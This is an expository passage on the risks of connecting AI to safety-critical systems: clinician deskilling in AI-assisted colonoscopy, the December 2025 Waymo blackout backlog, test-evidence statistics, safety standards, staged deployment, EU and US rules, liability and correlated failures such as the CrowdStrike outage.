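In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the next three months, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

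The share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres.

The main objection is that the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even with no change in the doctors' skill.

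Another result is consistent with this explanation. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients would lower the later detection rates both with and without the AI, but so would a loss of skill for which the AI only partly compensated. The study can't separate the two.

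*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera, and this time can strongly affect how many they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, so the effect on patients' health is also uncertain.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

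| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI.

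The two studies are compatible because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be little help if a hospital's AI failed during a working day, because its doctors would be in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

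In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied to these and other critics that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

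*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. Bainbridge's prediction is therefore plausible in medicine but unproven. Somewhat more evidence suggests that clinicians rely too much on AI while it is running. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking it.

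### The San Francisco blackout

Skilled supervisors can still fail if there are too few of them. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

When a Waymo car's software cannot reliably determine how to proceed, it contacts a human remote assistance agent. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the agent gives advice but does not take control. At a dark traffic light, the software treats the junction as a four-way stop but sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits for this approval, so a slow reply can leave it blocking the road.

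The timeline below combines Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power failure begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
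| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars peak |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals that day, but a spike in their requests for confirmation checks created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

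Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because staff put emergency work ahead of keeping records.

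Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The dispatchers knew which streets were blocked and what had to happen, but only Waymo could direct the cars remotely. Waymo knew of only two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. Eventually the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads.

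Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The software did drive the cars through most of the dark junctions, but its designers had made it depend on quick human answers, which were not available when many cars needed them.

### How the queue grows

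In an invented example, 40 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can clear 80 a minute. On a normal day, 8 requests arrive each minute, and the agents are idle 90% of the time. In a blackout, 160 arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 80 a minute, so after ten minutes 800 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait ten minutes for an agent.

This simple calculation overstates the backlog, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. Suppose there are 800 cars, each of which needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. If B cars are waiting, the number of new requests each minute is

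(800 − B)/5.

The backlog, B, stops growing at 400 cars, when new requests fall to the 80 per minute that the agents can clear. Half the fleet is then standing still and each car waits five minutes for an answer, even though the agents are working at full speed and every answer may be correct.

The agents could clear 160 requests a minute by spending 15 seconds on each instead of 30. This would eliminate the queue but halve the time for checking each request. Managers who measure only response times might mistake this for an improvement.

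The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If ten cars are stuck in a line, the front car has to move first, so answering the other nine first wastes time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some of the stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco were blocking each other, and warns that poor sorting of requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

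### When every device needs help at once

A company can normally share a few supervisors among many machines because the machines need help at different times. If each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, at unrelated moments, an average of eight need it at once, and 40 supervisors are more than enough. But a blackout makes hundreds of cars need help at the same time. Years of normal operation, with most supervisors idle, would not reveal this risk.

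Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). If all the cars sent a request at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The limit is the number of agents available to answer, since the typical one-way connection delay is only 150 milliseconds to agents in the US and 250 to those abroad.

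In an emergency, other people who could help are also busy. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 dispatchers received about 40% more calls than usual and the fire department's calls rose by 58%, so the city had less time to move the cars that the power failure had stopped.

More remote agents would not fix every such case, because a car with a dead battery needs someone on the street to move or charge it. In July 2026, holiday traffic jams in San Francisco drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several more stalled during floods in November.

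Office software can have the same problem. If 500 AI agents use one payment service and it starts returning an unfamiliar error, all 500 may request human approval within a minute. An approval rule that works for one agent can therefore fail for a large group.

### What the remedies cost

Making the devices more independent reduces the number of requests. If each of the 800 cars in the example needed an answer every 15 minutes instead of every five, they would send at most 53 requests a minute, well within the agents' capacity. Waymo has taken this approach and can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their need for confirmation.

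The drawback is that fewer people check the cars' decisions. If one in 2,000 checks by agents prevents a dangerous crossing, removing 4,000 checks would allow about two more dangerous crossings. The loss of safety is smaller if the agents' advice is sometimes wrong. Companies told a Senate inquiry that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

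A car that needs help could also move out of its lane to wait. Smith asks whether such a car keeps moving safely or simply pauses in traffic. Leaving the lane would make a slow answer less harmful, but the car has to find a suitable place without help.

Keeping staff in reserve preserves the human check when requests surge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the example, about 40 more agents would be enough to handle the blackout's 160 requests a minute, but they would have little to do on most days and could lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned. They could do related work in the meantime, such as helping passengers. Reserve agents could not help the cars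 if the outage also cut the wireless link to them.

About half of the remote helpers for Waymo's autonomous vehicles are in the Philippines and half are in the US, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One local disaster is therefore unlikely to stop all of them from working, but it could still lead to more requests from vehicles than the helpers can answer.

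A company can also agree with a city in advance on what its fleet will do in an emergency. For example, when the average wait for an agent passes one minute, the cars could stop accepting passengers and leave the affected area. During the blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. An early trigger matters because cars returning to a depot may have to cross more dark junctions, which could explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

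An early trigger causes false alarms that interrupt robotaxi service. Stopping the cars during an evacuation could also strand people who depend on them. A company might need different plans for a power failure and an approaching fire, with someone responsible for choosing between them.

Drills can show whether such plans work. SFMTA wants California to require driverless-car companies to have emergency plans and practise with city agencies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Waymo told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. Koopman wants regulators to make companies prove they could handle an earthquake. Drills take up emergency workers' time and can't cover faults that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as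 responses to known faults.

People can keep their skills in use by practising without the AI. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues propose similar sessions for doctors, with the AI switched off.

How much patients lose from AI-off sessions depends on how much the AI helps. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. At those rates, a hospital that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the AI off for 100 of them would find adenomas in eight fewer patients. At Zhou's own hospital, AI made no significant difference, so the sessions might not harm patients at all. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, which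 would show how much the AI helps and how well doctors could manage if it failed.

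## What evidence and what rules should come before connection?

Hospitals can compare doctors' results with and without an AI tool because the tool is already in use. An operator who plans to let a learned controller open valves or steer cars needs evidence before the controller is put into use. Tests reveal common failures quickly, but ruling out rare ones soon takes an impractical number of tests.

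### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a device fails with probability F in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, testers who see a clean record can reject that value of F with 95% confidence. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives F ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials the true failure rate could still be 1%.

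*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

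The number of miles required also depends on how much confidence regulators want. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million. At 99% confidence, the requirement is 422 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate close to that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A fleet with half as many deaths per mile would have to drive twice as far to record the same number of deaths.

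Other estimates of the distance needed to show an improvement over human drivers range from 5 billion to 30 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises these models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This criticism applies less to Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 8.8 billion miles, because they use the normal approximation only where they expect more than 30 events, and their estimate of 275 million miles doesn't depend on it.

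Waymo's cars have driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, but most of that distance came after the public could ride in them. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for a robotaxi, since it includes deaths on freeways and motorcycles. The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble later use, so a clean record from dry streets, however long, is poor evidence about safety in snow.

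### Failure rates in safety standards

IEC 61508 is an international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable equipment working correctly. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that operate continuously, each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures. The last column applies the 3/n rule to one device running continuously.

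| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free test needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | One in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | One in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

At an average speed of 25 mph, the US road death rate equals about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, which is between the limits for SIL 2 and SIL 3. The comparison is rough because a dangerous failure doesn't always kill someone.

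Engineers can't wait centuries, so they combine tests with other evidence. For hardware, they calculate how often a whole device would fail from records of how often each type of part fails, taking backup parts into account. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start, so engineers rely on a disciplined process of specifying what the program must do, tracing each requirement to the code, and reviewing and testing the result. The methods are stricter at higher levels.

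Learned software fits this process badly. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers train a model to recognise one. They also can't trace a requirement to particular numbers inside the model. Tests of ordinary software often aim to run every line of code, but a simple neural network performs almost the same calculations for every input, so testing it on a single photograph could run every line. Retraining can also change every number at once, so a reviewer has no small edit to inspect.

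The ISO and IEC standards bodies have started to address this. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI covers using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. A companion document covers whether people can observe a system, take control from it and verify that they can do so.

Putting a conventional safeguard around the AI makes the evidence much easier to collect. Suppose a learned controller sends at most ten dangerous commands a year, and an interlock fails to stop at most one in 1,000 of them. The combined system would then allow about one dangerous action a century. Confirming that rate by watching the whole system would take 300 years without a dangerous action, but engineers could trigger the interlock 3,000 times on a test bench and measure the controller's error rate within months. The calculation assumes that the interlock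 is no more likely to fail when the controller does, which would be wrong if both relied on the same sensor.

### Connecting in stages

A water company that wants a learned model to set its pump speeds can give the model access to the pumps gradually.

| Stage | What the company can learn | What it can't learn yet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the model handles thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | The effect of anything the simulator leaves out |
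| Hardware tests | Whether real controllers receive and obey commands on time | How the whole water network responds |
| Shadow running, with live data but no authority | How the model copes with stale, missing or unusual readings | What would have happened if the pumps had obeyed |
| Limited authority | The real effects of small changes | The effects of large changes |
| Wider authority | Performance across normal operation | How the model handles very rare events |

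CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar order. Operators would start on test equipment, where crude simulations let them repeat tests quickly, and add realistic hardware later. They would move the AI to the live plant only after "sufficient" testing, though the agencies don't say how much is sufficient.

Shadow running, in which the AI proposes actions but doesn't carry them out, gives less assurance than its length suggests. By the 3/n rule, 30 days without a dangerous proposal rule out only rates above about one every ten days, at 95% confidence. A safe record in June is also little evidence of how the AI would handle frozen pipes in January.

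The pumps also don't act on the model's commands during shadow running, so those commands never affect its next readings. The room-temperature controller that oscillated because of a delayed reading could have passed this test, since each correction would have looked reasonable on its own. Only giving the controller limited authority over the real plant, or testing it in a simulation that included the delay, would reveal the problem.

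The water company might first let the model set pump speeds within 5% of the old program's choice, at one station and while staff are present. It could widen the limit to 10% after three months that include a heatwave. It should decide in advance when to withdraw the model's authority, because people who have invested in a project can find reasons to excuse a bad week. It might return to the old program if pressure falls below a set limit even once, or if the model's predictions are off by more than 10% for an hour.

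Random variation can also trigger such a threshold. If it alone breaks the prediction limit in one hour out of 1,000, the company would needlessly withdraw the model about nine times a year. Requiring two bad hours in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms if the hours were independent, but it would leave a faulty model running for an extra hour. The company also has to keep the old program working, and staff need to practice returning to it.

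### How old evidence loses value

A test record covers one version of the software under the conditions of the test. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles. If a company with a fleet that size changed its software every two months and counted only the miles since the last change, it would have about 35 million miles for each version. Even if no one died in those miles, the true death rate could be nearly eight times that of human drivers.

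Restarting the record from zero after every update is too strict. A change to how a car parks may have no effect on how it merges with traffic, so much of the earlier record would still be useful. But the company has to show that the change is isolated, and the update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses shows how hard that can be. Engineers can replay recorded situations with the new version, but a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had moved differently.

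Test results also become less reliable through drift, when operating conditions move away from those the model was trained on. If a new factory raises water demand by 15%, the pump model may make errors that did not appear in its tests. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs, set bounds for safe operation and validate retrained models in simulation before using them. They also recommend keeping a backup of a known good state. Restoring it can undo a bad update but does little about drift, because the older version was also trained on the earlier conditions.

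### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives the most detailed official advice on connecting AI to industrial equipment. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published it on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

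Understanding AI includes training staff to check its output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. It also includes agreeing which duties belong to the operator, the AI developer, the equipment supplier and the company that integrates their products.

The agencies want operators who are considering AI for a task to ask first whether established technology would do the job. In a fictional example, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The main risk it identifies is replacing parts too early, which is much less serious than the risk from an AI that runs the generator.

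The agencies also advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks generators 10,000 times a year and ten of those checks involve a real fault. If it catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, staff will receive about 100 false alarms and nine real ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so a company could connect AI to its plant just by replacing an old device. The agencies tell buyers to demand details of any AI features, control over whether they are on, and notice if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice. They also tell buyers to ask whether the equipment works without a constant internet connection.

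The agencies say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because these models can invent plausible but false information. Keeping a model away from the controls removes only part of the risk, since an engineer could still rely on its faulty summary of a manual when making a safety decision.

The agencies prefer a one-way data flow, which prevents an AI outside the plant network from sending commands back. A company that wants closed-loop control therefore has to run the model inside the plant or give up some protection against attackers. For data that passes to the business network, the agencies recommend an audited staging area.

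The agencies advise limiting active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest adding points where people can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails. The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits. The agencies leave open whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for industrial use.

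### The EU's rules for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act is binding and treats AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Sharma and Pursiainen list the resulting duties, which include documentation, robustness, monitoring after release and incident reporting. The Act allows full automation, but developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, the design must include built-in limits the system cannot override.

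The European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk in May 2026. A law firm's briefing on them, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), sets out three conditions, all of which an infrastructure system must meet:

- The provider intends it to be a safety component.
- It helps to manage or operate digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
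- Authorities have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. A safety component must also directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, so software that only improves efficiency or lowers costs doesn't qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples.

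| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Analyses traffic flow without directly changing the signals |
| Detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Predicts when roads will need maintenance, as one precaution among several |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water system | Forecasts demand for electricity |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Warns a grid control room of likely outages, as one precaution among several |

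The two systems in the last row both inform a person who then decides, so a provider could struggle to tell which description fits its product. The Commission also excludes a supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players and affect the grid's stability, but it considers the link to potential harm indirect. Forecasts can help determine which power plants run, so this exclusion leaves an important route from AI output to physical action outside the high-risk rules.

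The draft guidelines are broader for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. AI in these products counts as a safety component if its failure could be dangerous, whatever purpose the provider gives. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which qualifies because a failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

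The guidelines are not binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to infrastructure on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that deadline, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

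One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

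McCann FitzGerald reports that infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Private operators therefore have a reason to connect systems before that date and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the systems safer. Systems already in use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Duties in the United States

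The joint guidance creates no legal duties, and the US has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure. Binding US duties mostly depend on the sector. Grid operators and large power producers must meet mandatory reliability standards whatever software they use. Medical device makers often need FDA review before they sell a product, and brokers must have controls that check orders before those orders reach the market.

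US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal government does not approve driving software before release, but it can investigate and require a recall if a safety defect appears. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Rules also differ between sectors, so a US company may need official permission to connect AI to a medical device but not to a building's cooling plant.

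### Who answers for harm

If the water company's model bursts a main and floods a row of houses, the developer may have trained the model badly, the integrator may have connected it to the wrong valve, and the water company may have ignored a warning. Sharma and Pursiainen caution that delegating decisions to autonomous systems can make it unclear who is responsible. The AI cannot pay compensation, so the law has to assign the loss to a person or an organisation.

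In a negligence claim, the homeowners would generally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. An EU directive adopted in 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product for this purpose. A defect can still be hard to prove if nobody knows why a model produced a particular command.

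Records from staged connection can help settle such disputes. If the company skipped shadow running, or kept using the model after it had crossed a withdrawal threshold, the homeowners would have stronger evidence of carelessness. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell whether the AI, a person or another machine acted. Contracts can divide the cost among the companies, but they generally can't take away the rights of people who never signed them.

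Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a weaker one when an accident could cause more damage than they can pay for. A developer worth €5 million can lose only that much in a lawsuit, even if it causes €500 million of damage. Compulsory insurance would help victims and give insurers a reason to ask for test results, although insurers too would have little data on rare failures.

### The cost of waiting

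Demanding more evidence can itself lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the argument that cars released before they match the average human driver might improve faster and save more lives overall. It also gives the counterargument that public anger after a crash could stop the industry.

Suppose driverless cars could take over 1% of US driving, or about 30 billion miles a year. At the 2013 rate, about 327 people would die over that distance with human drivers. If the cars would change that number by 20% in either direction, the wrong decision would lead to about 65 more deaths a year, whether it was delaying safer cars or releasing more dangerous ones. The fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles in under four months, enough for regulators to learn whether the cars were safer, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

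A smaller release limits that risk. Human drivers average about one death per 100 million miles, so cars twice as dangerous would average about two. Driving 100 million miles wouldn't be enough to prove the cars safe, but it could reveal a very dangerous fleet and would produce plenty of evidence about injuries. Kalra and Paddock likewise call for regulation designed from the outset to change as the technology develops, and for better ways to assess safety than test driving alone.

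When the benefit is money, waiting often costs little. The learned controller that ran a university's cooling plant used about 9% less energy than the old program. If electricity for such a plant costs €100,000 a year, three months of shadow running would cost about €2,250 in lost savings. An operator might reasonably shorten that period, because the likely result of a failure is a warm building. A chemical plant might save a similar amount on cooling its reactor, but a single explosion could cost more than centuries of those savings.

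## Can systems that each work well fail together?

Companies usually test AI systems one at a time before connecting them. These tests can show that a car charger follows its commands or that a pump controller maintains its pressure, but not what happens when thousands of such devices share a grid, a supplier or a price. Four mechanisms can make a system fail even when its parts pass their own tests.

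| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| Same response to the same signal | Many devices react correctly to one event, and their combined reaction is too large |
| Common-cause failure | Many components fail at once because they share a fault, input or supplier |
| Cascade | One failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail in turn |
| Feedback between controllers | Each controller reacts to changes that the others have made, and the corrections grow |

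None of these mechanisms requires learned software, and the best-documented recent cases involve fixed rules. Those cases are good evidence of how the mechanisms work, but not of how often AI will trigger them.

### Tight coupling

All four mechanisms are more dangerous in tightly coupled systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its parts have so little slack between them that a change in one quickly forces changes in others. A furniture workshop with a month's supply of timber is loosely coupled to its sawmill, because the sawmill can close for a week without stopping the workshop. A power grid has no such stock, so a failed power station affects every other generator within seconds.

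Perrow worried most about systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, where "complex" means that their parts can affect each other in ways the operators do not expect. He called accidents in such systems normal because he thought they were bound to happen eventually, not because they were frequent. He also thought these systems were hard to manage, because operators need to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires responses planned in advance.

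Automation can tighten the links between loosely connected systems. If a grid operator has to phone a factory and ask it to use less power, the call takes minutes, and someone at the factory may notice if the request makes no sense. With an automatic link, the factory responds faster, but no one there checks the request first.

### Half a million chargers

Suppose 500,000 homes have 7-kilowatt car chargers, and each charger starts when the price of electricity drops at midnight. Together they add 3.5 gigawatts (GW) of demand. A sudden rise in demand affects the grid's frequency in the same way as losing that amount of generation. Continental Europe sizes its fastest reserve, which steadies the frequency within seconds, for a loss of 3 GW. The chargers' demand would exceed the whole reserve even though nothing had broken and every owner was getting cheap electricity.

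A random delay greatly reduces the jump in demand. If each charger waits a random time between zero and a set maximum, demand rises steadily over that period.

| Longest delay | Extra demand added in any 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 3,500 MW at once |
| 5 minutes | 350 MW |
| 10 minutes | 175 MW |
| 30 minutes | About 58 MW |

With a 30-minute maximum delay, about 8,330 chargers start in each half-minute, and chance typically changes that number by only about 90, which is less than 1 MW of demand. Total demand still reaches 3.5 GW by half past midnight, and power stations have to supply it, but the grid operator can plan for a gradual rise.

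The delays have to be independent. If a programming error gave every charger the same "random" number, the full 3.5 GW would still arrive at once, only later. Learned software could also cancel the effect of the delays without any error. If several manufacturers trained their chargers on the same price records, the chargers might all learn to start at the same minute, even if the companies shared no code.

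### Data centres that leave the grid together

In July 2024, a large group of data centres in Virginia reacted to the same disturbance at nearly the same moment. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains what happened in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Many short circuits are brief, so automatic equipment switches a line back on after a fault. This one was permanent, and repeated attempts to switch the line back on from both ends caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

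Data centres use batteries to keep their computers running through such dips. Many were also set to move to their backup supply after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay there until someone switched them back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that point, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that 60 data centres disconnected.

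Both rules make sense alone. Switching a line back on restores power quickly after a brief fault, and counting dips protects computers from an unreliable supply. Together, they caused one broken device to cut demand by as much as a large power station can supply, because the attempts to restore the line caused the repeated dips that the data centres were counting.

Losing demand raises both frequency and voltage. NERC found that neither rose enough to threaten reliability, contrary to the headline in Data Center Dynamics, although operators had to bring the voltage down. It was concerned that the same behaviour would become more dangerous as data centres grew.

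On 22 July 2026, a line failure in the same region led to a much larger loss of demand. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two losses were 67 seconds apart, according to preliminary times in Wharton's presentation *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). The net drop in demand was about 3,800 MW, the largest such event PJM had seen.

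This time one group of disconnections caused another, so the event was a small cascade. It ended there, and PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The computers may well have been running AI, but protection equipment controlled when they disconnected, and the counting rule that NERC describes involves no learning.

### One faulty update

Common-cause failures are hard to see in the records of single devices. Suppose a city has 1,000 pumps, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one pump fails on an average day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If every failure instead comes from a fault in shared software, all 1,000 fail together about once every 2.7 years. Any one pump has the same failure rate in both cases, so the city cannot distinguish them by testing a single pump.

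On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The failure disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks that had little in common except that they used the same software.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file and the program on customers' computers. The file allowed each attack-detection rule to use 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never had to look for it. The update included a rule that required a particular value, so the program tried to read an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

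CrowdStrike's separate program for checking updates also assumed there would be 21 pieces of data, so it approved the faulty rule. A checker gives little protection if it shares a wrong assumption with the thing it checks, as Xia found when an AI agent and its checker relied on the same false readings. The security product includes AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty rule was separate from them.

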